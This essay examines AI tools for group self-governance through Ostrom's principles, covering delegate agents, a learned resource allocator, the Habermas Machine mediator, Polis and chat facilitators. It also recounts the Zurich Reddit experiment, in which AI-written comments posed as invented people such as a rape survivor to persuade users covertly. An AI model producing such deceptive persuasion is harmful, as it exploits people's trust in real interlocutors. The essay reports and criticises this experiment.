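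Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted well over a thousand AI-written comments there from more than a dozen accounts, to test how persuasive a language model could be. Some comments were written under invented identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some of the replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their posting history. They told the moderators only after the experiment was finished. Their draft paper reported that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, and that no user had voiced suspicion that AI wrote them.

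The moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. They objected that nobody had consented and that people do not come to the forum to debate with AI or to be experimented on. They added that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's old posts, without posting anything in live discussions. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that a person had checked every comment before it went up. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first considered it disproportionate to stop publication. After Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish.

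The comments were excellent by the forum's own measure, the number of deltas they earned, but they damaged the basis for reciprocity. Someone who answers a stranger's account of abuse gives time and sympathy because they believe the stranger is real. Part of the harm came from ordinary deception and would also have occurred if a human researcher had invented the same past, but AI let a small team do this at scale without detection. The case also shows the limits of a disclosure rule, since the moderators learned of the breach only because the researchers confessed.

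### Delegates that deliberate for a member

AI can also enter a discussion openly, as somebody's representative. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where a software agent interviews its user and keeps notes on that person's views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent reviews the open discussions and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a common statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. A voting rule that compares the statements in pairs then picks the winner.

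Users do not need to be present or even know that a discussion is taking place. When a new statement arrives, the site inserts it in the middle of every earlier ranking until the agents next check in. A person can therefore briefly affect the result for a statement that neither they nor their agent has considered. Users can correct anything their agent wrote, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action that another model rates most likely to misrepresent them.

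Low and colleagues examined 140 discussions with 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted resembled one another more than those written after an interview with the user on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649, where identical texts score 1). In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes on the user did not make an opinion more distinctive. This suggests that the model's habits were replacing the users' views. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who complete an interview may differ from those who don't.

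Two language models judged the winning statements more representative than those from nine other methods. The models compared each statement with the agents' profiles and opinions, so the result does not show whether the users themselves would have agreed. A better test would have people state their own positions and then compare the outcome with the one their agents reached.

Few users were supervising what their agents said. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some had probably lost interest.

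By Ostrom's reasoning, such an agent is a tool and the member is the person it acts for, because the agent isn't harmed by a bad decision, gains nothing from a good one and has no reputation to protect. A group that follows this reasoning would count people instead of agents, so that nobody gains votes by running several, and would count an opinion only after the person had confirmed it. Confirming opinions would take up most of the time the agent was supposed to save, but without that check the agent would have a member's influence. Low and colleagues also leave open whether people change their minds when an agent deliberates for them. A group whose members no longer hear one another's reasons may be less able to settle the next dispute.

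### Whom the remedies shut out

Each way of rebuilding a boundary excludes some people the group would want.

| Remedy | What it can stop | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | One person using many accounts | People who need a pseudonym or lack documents |
| Vouching by members | Unknown senders | Newcomers without contacts |
| Disclosure rules | Unlabelled AI use by honest people | Honest users, if reviewers reject whatever they label |
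| Entry costs | Careless mass submissions | People without money, time or skill |

Identity checks would make bans harder to evade, but a verified person can still paste in machine-written text. The checks would also change who takes part, because many Wikipedia editors prefer not to reveal their names and many people who report flaws to curl use pseudonyms.

Vouching lets existing members decide who can take part. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system in which a project's contributors approve newcomers before they can submit code, and can "denounce" and block bad actors. Projects can share their lists, so a person trusted by one project need not start again at another, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. An unfair denunciation could presumably spread the same way. In *Vouch*, Willison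 quotes Hashimoto as saying that each project sets its own criteria. Vouching suits code, which usually comes from people who want a continuing role. It would work badly for curl's security reports, because most come from people unknown to the project, some of whom find real flaws.

The effect of a deposit that the project refunds for valid reports depends on whether there is also a reward. With a $500 reward and a $10 deposit, a sender whose reports are valid 1% of the time loses an average of $4.90 per report, while one whose reports are valid 5% of the time, the rate at curl in mid-2025, gains $15.50. Without a reward, even a volunteer whose reports are valid 95% of the time loses an average of 50 cents per report. Stenberg thought a fee was too hostile for an open project and that managing the money would be a nuisance.

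A project can instead require work from reporters. Stenberg now asks them for a short opening paragraph written by a human, a script that demonstrates the fault, a proposed fix if they can manage one, and answers to the team's questions for as long as the case is open. The script now takes little work, because AI can produce one with "a prompt or two". Staying available for weeks still takes effort from a person, and it gives the team someone they can deal with again.

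## AI that divides a shared pool among its users

Once a group knows who its members are, it has to decide what each may take and must contribute. Under Ostrom's second principle, these rules should fit local conditions, such as when a river runs low, and users should benefit in proportion to the labour, materials or money they put in.

Some farmers meet both conditions by switching between two rules. Cox and colleagues describe irrigation communities in the Taos Valley of New Mexico that normally share water according to how much land each member owns, which also determines how much maintenance that member owes. When water is scarce, the communities instead ensure that everyone has enough to survive. Farmers in Peru also suspend proportional shares in a shortage and guarantee every household a minimum.

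An AI allocator could make such adjustments every day. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities tested this idea in online games with nearly 5,000 people, who had no say in how the allocator worked.

### A field of 200 flowers

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, built a game for four players around a field that holds up to 200 flowers. Each round, a manager offers flowers from the field to the players. Players return as much of their own offer as they like and keep the rest as earnings. The returned flowers grow by 40% and go back into the field. If R is the number of flowers in the field, e is what a player receives and c is what that player returns, then:

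new R = min(200, R − Σe + 1.4 × Σc)

An empty field never recovers. To keep the field full, the group must return 1/1.4 of what it receives, so it can keep about 29%. From a full field, that is 57 flowers a round, or about 14 each, for as long as the game lasts. If everyone keeps everything in the first round, they earn 50 each and the game ends. A group that keeps the field full has earned more than that in total by the fourth round.

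The field can shrink sharply in a single round. A screenshot in the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) shows a round in which all four players received 50 flowers. Two returned nothing and the others returned 14 and 28. Those 42 flowers grew to 58.8, so the field lost more than two-thirds of its flowers.

### Equal and proportional shares

Koster and colleagues first tried managers that followed a fixed formula, a weighted mix of equal shares and shares proportional to each player's last contribution:

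offer = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player's last contribution / everyone's last contributions)

The weight w is 1 for equal shares and 0 for proportional ones. Suppose the manager leaves 20 flowers in the field and the players return 40, 30, 20 and 10, for a total of 100, which grows to 140. The manager then has 160 to divide.

| Returned last round | Equal (w = 1) | Even mix (w = 0.5) | Proportional (w = 0) |
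|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 52 | 64 |
| 30 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
| 20 | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| 10 | 40 | 28 | 16 |

Equal shares reward free riding, because a returned flower adds 1.4 to the field but the person who returned it gets only a quarter of that, 0.35, in the next offer.

Proportional shares remove this temptation. When the field is below its limit of 200 and the manager offers all of it, the formula gives each player 1.4 times what that player returned. The shared field then works like four private savings accounts, so no player can benefit from what another returns.

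The drawback is that a player who returns nothing even once never receives flowers again. That player's share of the last contributions is zero, so the next offer is zero, and the player then has nothing to return. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap. Moderately selfish players fall into it too. If a player returns half of every offer, the offers shrink by 30% each round, from 50 flowers to 35 and then 24.5. After eleven rounds the offer is below one flower, the smallest amount anyone can return. Under the even mix, someone who returned nothing would still receive 20 of the 160 flowers and could start contributing again.

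### Training the planner

The researchers wanted a neural network to find a better way of dividing the field, but training one takes far more games than people could play. They therefore recorded 537 games and trained other networks to imitate the players. Some of the games used random offers or formulas like those above, and others used an early version of the network. Each imitating network received the information a player would have seen (the current offers, everyone's last contributions and the size of the field) and predicted how much that player would return.

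The planner then repeatedly divided the field among four of these simulated players. Koster and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to increase a chosen reward. The reward was the total number of flowers that all the players kept over 40 rounds, regardless of how equally the flowers were divided.

### Results with real players

The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each way of dividing the field. Each group played 40 rounds without knowing the number in advance. The table shows inequality as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything.

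| Manager | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Even mix | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% | Just over 0.2 |

The paper is ambiguous about whether the last 55% figure is a share of all 40 games or only of the 26 that lasted. Only a share of all 40 gives a whole number of games, 22.

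Groups with the planner earned about 150% more than groups with the proportional rule, which was the best of the three formulas. Inequality was even lower under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because everyone earned little. The planner's advantage was that more players stayed in the game, whereas games under the proportional rule often ended with one person tending the field alone. The field did not last significantly longer under the planner than under the proportional rule.

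The planner often cut off players who returned little, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also divided the flowers more equally when the field was full. To confirm that this depended on how full the field was, the researchers gave the planner false figures for it in simulated games. The planner's offers were about as unequal as those of the proportional rule when the figure was 90% too low, and became more equal when it was too high.

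### A rule the players could understand

Koster and colleagues then tried to reproduce this behaviour with a formula. They kept the mix of equal and proportional shares but let the weight depend on the size of the field:

w = (R/200)^22

The large exponent keeps shares almost proportional until the field is nearly full. At 160 flowers, w is 0.007, and the four offers in the earlier example differ from the proportional ones by less than 0.2 of a flower. At 190, w is 0.32, and at 200 everyone gets 50 flowers. A player who returned nothing receives less than one flower until the field reaches about 169, but 15 at 190. Earlier simulations had shown that readmitting people sooner gave them too few flowers to play with.

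In the second experiment, with 40 groups per manager, players earned more under the planner and under this simple rule than under proportional shares. Earnings under the planner and the simple rule did not differ significantly, but the simple rule left players more equal. In the third experiment, with 80 groups per manager, players earned more under a planner retrained on more games than under the simple rule, again with more inequality. They still preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

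The wording of the instructions may have influenced these ratings. The researchers told players how the simple rule worked, but said only that the planner aimed to earn everyone as much as possible. Players could also reasonably have found the planner unfair. According to the preprint's supplement, it sometimes cut off people who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the simple rule seldom did.

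In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either the retrained planner or proportional shares. The researchers told the groups with proportional shares that the field would last forever if everyone kept 29%. Even with this information, those groups earned less than the groups under the planner in all three games, and their earnings fell from the first game to the third while earnings under the planner rose.

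The good results come mostly from a policy of favouring contributors while the field is low and readmitting everyone once it is nearly full. The neural network was useful for finding that policy but isn't needed to apply it, since a one-line formula did nearly as well as the planner. All the participants were paid volunteers from the UK and the US, so people elsewhere might respond differently.

### Proportional to what?

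The proportional rule matches benefits to contributions exactly, yet none of its 40 groups finished with all four players. This may not count against the second principle, because the game measures contributions differently from the way the farmers do. In Taos, someone with little land owes little work and can meet the obligation in full. The game counts the flowers returned, regardless of how many the player received. Someone who receives 60 flowers and returns 30 gets nearly four times as much in the next round as someone who receives 10 and returns 8, although the first gave up 50% and the second 80%.

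*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes an earlier game from the same research programme, in which players had unequal incomes. One player received 10 coins a round, and the others received as few as 2. Players paid into a public fund, which grew by 60%, and an AI planner trained to win their votes divided it among them. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reports that this planner learned to pay players according to the share of their income they had contributed, and to withhold money from those who had contributed a small share. Players preferred it to several alternatives, including policies that human players had used as planner. Proportionality therefore seems to work better when it takes account of what each person can afford, as the rules in Taos do.

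### Plenty and scarcity

The planner and the simple rule share more equally when flowers are plentiful and more proportionally when they are scarce. The farmers in Taos and Peru do the reverse with water, and each approach suits its circumstances. The field regrows only from what players return, so giving the last flowers to the most reliable contributors rebuilds it fastest, and a player who gets nothing only earns less. Giving water to the hardest workers does not refill a river faster, and a family without water loses its crop. An irrigation district that adopted the planner's rule could cut off its poorest members in a drought.

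Ostrom's second principle implies that a good rule depends on local conditions, and the results are consistent with this. But the principle is too general to predict which way the rule should change in a shortage.

A later simulation suggests that the answer depends on what happens to people who run out of resources. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, placed 50 simulated agents in a network, each sharing small pools with its neighbours. The agents spent resources on upkeep every round, could not contribute if their resources fell below a minimum, and tended to copy neighbours who were doing better. Equal shares reduced cooperation to almost nothing. Proportional shares kept about half of the agents cooperating, while the others fell into lasting poverty.

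A learned planner did much better over 200 rounds. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, its offers resembled a mix of equal and proportional shares. The equal part had a weight of about 40% in the poorest neighbourhoods and less than 5% in slightly richer ones. The planner protected the poor when resources were scarce, as the irrigators do. The likely reason is that when an agent falls below the minimum, its neighbours lose a contributor.

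The planner was less reliable outside its training conditions. When Oin and colleagues ran it for 20,000 rounds on new networks, cooperation eventually declined on two of the four types. A simpler formula derived from the planner's behaviour kept cooperation high on all four. It adjusted the shares to a neighbourhood's wealth and the number of neighbours the agent at its centre had. A version that ignored the number of neighbours worked well only on networks where every agent had the same number. These results support fitting rules to local conditions, though only for agents that follow one fixed rule for copying one another.

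Training the planner also required human guidance. All eight attempts failed when it learned entirely by itself, but seven of eight succeeded when it began by imitating formulas that people had written, including the simple rule from the flower game.

### What the game leaves out

In the first experiment, the planner kept the field from running out in 26 of 40 groups whose members could neither talk nor make rules. This is evidence that users don't have to make the rules for a shared resource to last, though Ostrom never claimed that they did. The experiments cannot show that a planner does better than a self-governing group, because none of the groups were allowed to govern themselves. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players in other laboratory games contribute more when they can communicate or penalise free riders.

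The game also removes much of the work that Ostrom's principles address. Players can take only the flowers that the manager offers them, so nobody can poach, and the manager can cut someone off without effort or expense. The planner receives an exact record of every contribution. On a real canal, somebody has to find out who opened a gate at night and then enforce the penalty, and the effort and expense could use up much of what a better allocation rule gained.

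The planner also lacks local knowledge. It receives only the last offers, the last contributions and the size of the field, so it can't distinguish a farmer who contributes little because of illness from one who is cheating. Neighbours could often find out by asking. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) treats this lack of information as a central difficulty and adds a component that infers simulated members' hidden traits from their behaviour.

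The players also could not change the rule if conditions changed. When Koster and colleagues lowered the growth rate or the size of the field in simulations, results worsened by about the same amount under every manager, including the planner. A group could propose a specific change to the simple rule much more easily than to a neural network. For example, players who thought the rule too harsh could propose lowering the exponent from 22 to 5. With 160 flowers in the field, someone who had returned nothing would then receive 13 flowers instead of 0.3.

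The planner was not accountable to the players either. A questionnaire asked them whether they could think of a policy that would have been better for everyone, but their answers could not change anything. The researchers had also chosen the planner's goal. In further simulations, the more weight they gave to equality, the less the players earned in total. A self-governing group would have to settle that conflict of values itself.

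Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that an AI planner could take its goal from people's votes, but add that voting alone leaves out deliberation and representative institutions. They also warn that people may change their behaviour to influence a system if they know it is learning from them. They report that researchers in the field do not consider such planners ready for real use, especially for sensitive matters like redistributing wealth.

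None of these experiments measured group capacity. Earnings under the planner rose over three games, which shows that players learned to respond to it, but they might not have managed without it. A fourth game in which the players had to agree on their own way of dividing the field would test this. Groups that had used the simple rule should do better than groups that had used the planner, because they would already know a workable rule and could start by discussing its exponent.

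## AI mediators that draft a group's common statement

The players in the flower game could only respond to a rule that somebody else had chosen. Under Ostrom's third principle, they would be able to help change it. In the field studies, groups whose members could help change the rules succeeded far more often than other groups.

Taking part in making the rules should help because users know things an outsider doesn't, such as which field floods first, and can change a rule when it stops working. They are also more likely to keep a rule they regard as their own. Someone who has heard the neighbours agree to a rule has reason to expect them to comply, which is what Ostrom's conditional promise requires. Similarly, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reports that citizens accept even unfavourable outcomes more readily if they believe the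 process was fair and inclusive.

Participation is slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States took 20 years to change its formula for allocating donated kidneys. Critics had asked whether the old formula discriminated against elderly people and ignored differences in medical urgency. Patients, advocates and experts took part in rounds of public consultation, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the new formula, which weighs ten variables.

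An AI mediator could speed up the drafting of a text after members say what they want and before they vote. In most groups, a chair or secretary writes that text. The drafter has some power even if the members have the final vote, because members can choose only among the options they are given.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI mediator named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,700 people in the UK, typically in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

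1. Each member privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
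6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those.
8. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The members vote in steps 5, 7 and 8, but the election in step 4 is a simulation. Software predicts each member's ballot, and nobody sees the losing statements. If the predictions are wrong, a statement that most members would have liked may be discarded before anyone reads it. But of the parts that researchers removed to test their effect, the simulated election contributed most to the members' approval of the statements, according to Tessler and colleagues in 2026.

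### The choice of voting rule

Suppose five irrigators are considering three statements about sharing water. Statement A divides the water by land area. Statement B does the same in normal years but gives every household an equal share in a drought. Statement C always gives every household an equal share. The three irrigators with large plots rank A first, B second and C third, and the two with small plots rank them in the reverse order.

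The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. If statement A beats both B and C by three votes to two, A wins. The method needs a further step only when the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It then compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest victory. Near-identical statements do not split the vote under this method, which is useful when a model has written 16 variations on the same opinions.

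A rule that protects the least satisfied member instead compares the lowest rank each statement receives. Two members rank A last and three rank C last, but nobody ranks B last, so B wins.

Both selection rules have drawbacks. Most of the irrigators support A, but two of the five would have to follow the rule they like least, and a canal without paid guards depends on their cooperation. B avoids this problem, but the selection rule that favours it gives each member more power to obstruct. If one large landholder moves B to last place, every statement is ranked last by someone, and the selection rule no longer favours B.

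The choice between these voting rules is a collective-choice rule, because it determines how members' wishes become the rules they live under. In the Habermas Machine, the researchers made this choice and built it into the software. Tessler and colleagues call the voting rule a "transparent lever" that designers could adjust to give minorities more weight. It would be transparent to the irrigators only if somebody told them about it, and they could use it only if they had the authority to change it. An earlier version of the system tried rules ranging from weighing everyone's approval equally to counting only the most dissatisfied member. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) searches for wording that suits the least satisfied member, and tests the method on discussions from the Habermas Machine.

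The instructions to the drafting model can matter as much as the voting rule. On Habermolt, a website where software agents deliberate for their users, Low and colleagues replaced the Schulze method with another way of counting the same rankings, and the scores of the winning statements barely changed. But telling a model to be specific roughly doubled its statements' practicality scores, from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5 according to one AI judge and from 1.4 to 2.9 according to another. When the judges compared how well the statements represented people, one picked the specific statements over the ordinary ones in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%.

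### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly picking one person in each to write the group's statements. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, so the result mainly shows that the task is hard for an amateur. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view.

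After the critiques, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. They might have liked it simply because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran 50 more groups in which everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the system that never received the critiques. Members gave higher rankings to the statements based on their critiques. This is the most direct evidence from the experiments that members' contributions improved the text, which is part of what one would expect from the third principle.

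The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split 80–20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Scores did not change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.

Views converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be private mediation itself rather than AI. In private mediation, a go-between hears each person separately and then proposes a text. The experiments included no groups that discussed the question among themselves, so they cannot show whether a mediator works better than a conversation.

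To measure the weight given to minority opinions, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 after the critiques, which was more than their share. But members' views shifted more often towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

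The approach also increased agreement within groups when 200 people, chosen to reflect the UK population, met online in three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a real citizens' assembly.

### When the software misjudges a member

The extra weight for minorities comes from this system and its critique step, and other language models may not provide it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries consistently under-represented minority views. A group that pastes its members' opinions into an ordinary chatbot could have the same problem. The study also found that AI judges' ratings of summary quality correlated only weakly with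 people's ratings (below 0.4), which is a reason to discount results that rest on such judges, including Habermolt's.

The predicted rankings may also be less accurate for some members than for others. Tessler and colleagues warn that the system could misread people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. In an irrigation association, a farmer who writes poorly may have as much at stake as anyone else. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members their predicted rankings and letting them correct any errors.

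Dropping the human votes to save time would be riskier still, because a forecast of agreement can't replace asking people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each participant with an AI agent that started from the same answer. The agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their agreement did not indicate whether the group was right. The Habermas Machine predicts rankings instead of simulating a conversation, so its errors may differ.

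In a group of 1,000, nobody can easily check whether the common statement includes opinions the model invented, and a statement that everyone can endorse may say very little. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would draft a common statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. This structure resembles Ostrom's nested enterprises and would let people check their own table's statement before it was merged with others. It still needs testing on real groups.

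### Polis: a map instead of a statement

Polis, an online platform that cities and national governments have used, leaves the writing to the participants. People submit short statements and vote on one another's. The votes form a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement. For the five irrigators, it might look like this:

| Member | Share by land area | Equal shares | Clean the canal in March | Fine those who miss the cleaning |
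|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plot 1 | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Large plot 2 | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Large plot 3 | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Small plot 1 | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Small plot 2 | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |

The software places people with similar rows close together and then divides them into opinion groups, a technique called clustering. Here it would separate the large landholders from the small ones without any information about their plots. It then looks for statements that every group supports, such as cleaning the canal in March. Fines have a three-to-two majority but don't qualify, because nobody in the second group wants them.

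In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call the assumption behind this the bridging hypothesis, which holds that a statement represents a population if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. Polis therefore protects opinion groups much as the rule favouring B protects individuals. This is also a choice about values, since a plain majority vote would have adopted the fines.

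Polis and the Habermas Machine have opposite strengths. Polis leaves disagreements visible, and in a small group anyone can check the result by counting votes. But the compromise in statement B can succeed in Polis only if a participant thinks of it and writes it down, whereas a language model can propose it even if no participant does. Polis also records that the small landholders oppose fines, but not why. Perhaps they cannot spare anyone on cleaning day, and a different day would solve the problem. A mediator that reads their opinions could detect this.

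### Objections and replies

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as the necessary result of a discussion, and so leaves no room for people to discover that their positions are irreconcilable. On this reading, Habermas thought that people must be open to agreement but need not reach it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement the system produces. Tessler and colleagues reply that a common statement can record that the group accepts one point and is divided on another, and can then serve as the agenda for the next discussion.

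The reply is right about what the system can write. But the system's developers trained it to win endorsement, and vague wording is often easier to endorse. Vagueness does limited harm in a conversation about national politics, whereas in a commons it postpones the dispute, as when the canal-cleaning rule did not settle whether a child counts as a worker.

Critics also worry about members' own reasoning, because participants write and rate alone and never have to defend a view to a neighbour or answer an objection. Palomo Hernández concludes that the system reduces people to supplying and rating material for a machine. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The developers accept that private mediation may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person, but point out that it frees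 people from social pressure. In their surveys, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and often said they had learned about other views.

Another way to meet this objection is to use AI only before the discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had some participants spend seven minutes with a chatbot that only asked questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. All the participants then discussed a policy without AI, in 391 groups of three. The researchers scored the discussions on measures including the quality of people's reasons and their respect for counterarguments.

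About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, and the written questions made no detectable difference. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Over the whole session, chatbot users did not change their opinions more than the other participants, which is evidence against the chatbot having steered them. The same language model served as chatbot and judge, although a human check of 108 messages supported its scoring. The study shows that AI can help people argue better among themselves shortly afterwards, but not that a system that writes the text for them has the same effect. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool with a similar aim. Its users practise finding a compromise themselves by revising a policy proposal and seeing how predicted support changes among real people whose interviews the system holds.

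Another objection is that the designers' values are hidden in the system. A language model generated the questions for the experiments from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could choose its own questions, but also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian because it maximises average approval. That was true of the 2022 predecessor, but the criticism no longer fits because the system now uses the Schulze method, which counts rankings and ignores how strongly people feel. The irrigators' example supports the narrower complaint that a system can give every ballot equal weight and still give the minority its last choice. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue more broadly against treating democratic problems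 as technical ones.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a design that responds to these critics. The system would link each clause of a statement to the opinions that probably influenced it, and members could challenge a clause that misrepresented them. Nothing would take effect until people had ratified it. Before starting, facilitators and members' representatives would agree on how much weight the software may give to endorsement, diversity and minority critiques, and sign the result as a "deliberation constitution". This way, members would help set a collective-choice rule that the developers now set for them. The design is still a blueprint, and a small group might find it more work than writing the statement by hand.

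### Statements that nobody has to obey

Ostrom's third principle predicts that people will follow and maintain rules they helped write. The experiments with the Habermas Machine could not test this because they had no shared resource, no continuing relationship among participants and no binding rules. Most participants came from a paid online research platform. They discussed national questions they had no power to act on, and endorsing a statement did not commit them to do anything. The preference for the machine's drafts and the eight-point rise in agreement therefore measure approval of a text, and people may approve of a text without being willing to limit their use of a shared resource.

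Repeated use could also make the tool less effective. Tessler and colleagues note that it assumes people state their opinions sincerely, and that some may learn to manipulate it with practice. Strangers in a one-hour study have little reason to try, but an irrigator who uses the tool every spring, and loses water when the vote goes against them, has both a reason to manipulate it and the time to learn how.

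The system's developers present its statements as proposals for people to approve or reject. Revel and Pénigaud recommend treating such results as a compass, and warn against making them binding or relying on them too much. A group that follows this advice keeps its formal authority over the rules, but may lose the ability to use it. One experiment could measure both. Groups playing the flower game could write their own sharing rule with an AI mediator, with a human mediator or by talking among themselves, and then play under it. Later the researchers would slow the flowers' growth and ask every group to revise its rule without help.

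The groups with a mediator might struggle at that point, because their members would have read only the final statement, not the opinions and critiques behind it. The irrigators would face the same difficulty if they adopted statement B and wanted to amend it years later. The large landholders would know that the rule switches to equal shares in a drought, but not which families had run out of water before and asked for the change. Publishing the opinions alongside the statement would solve this, but people might then write less candidly.

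## AI facilitators in live group discussion

Unlike a mediator, an AI facilitator leaves the writing to the members. Because they keep talking to one another, they hear the reasons behind a rule as well as its wording. Ostrom's third principle gives members the right to help change the rules, but a farmer who knows that the lower canal leaks benefits little from that right if he sits silent while two neighbours talk. A facilitator should help such a person contribute.

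### What a facilitator does at each turn

The facilitator in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) checks a group's chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it finds one, a language model scores three possible moves from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, and playing devil's advocate for a rival option. The nudge scores higher if someone has said nothing for eight to ten lines, and devil's advocate scores higher if everyone has agreed quickly. A move scores lower if the facilitator made it recently. If no score exceeds 70, the facilitator stays silent. Otherwise the model writes a message of fewer than 75 words. If somebody posts in the meantime, the system discards the draft and starts again.

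Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, distinguish process interventions, such as keeping time or inviting someone to speak, from content interventions, which add the facilitator's own judgement or information. Designers of AI facilitators mostly aim to intervene only in the process. But the two are hard to separate, because a facilitator playing devil's advocate argues for a particular option, and one summarising the discussion has to choose what to repeat.

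Four results of facilitation are easy to confuse. Decision quality is how good the group's choice is. Equality of speaking is how evenly members take part. Satisfaction is how much they like the discussion or the facilitator. Perceived legitimacy is whether they think the decision was made fairly, even if they lost.

### Decision quality

Researchers can measure decision quality most easily with a hidden-profile task, in which the group has enough information to find the best option but no member has enough alone. Córdova and colleagues asked groups of three to choose among three candidates for a professorship. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others could not. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings.

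| Who is looking | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The experiment had 414 participants in 138 groups. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one that wrote to the whole group, and a third had a private one for each member. None of the facilitators knew the ratings in advance. A decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for A. Fifteen of the 46 groups without a facilitator (33%) decided correctly, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) in each of the other conditions.

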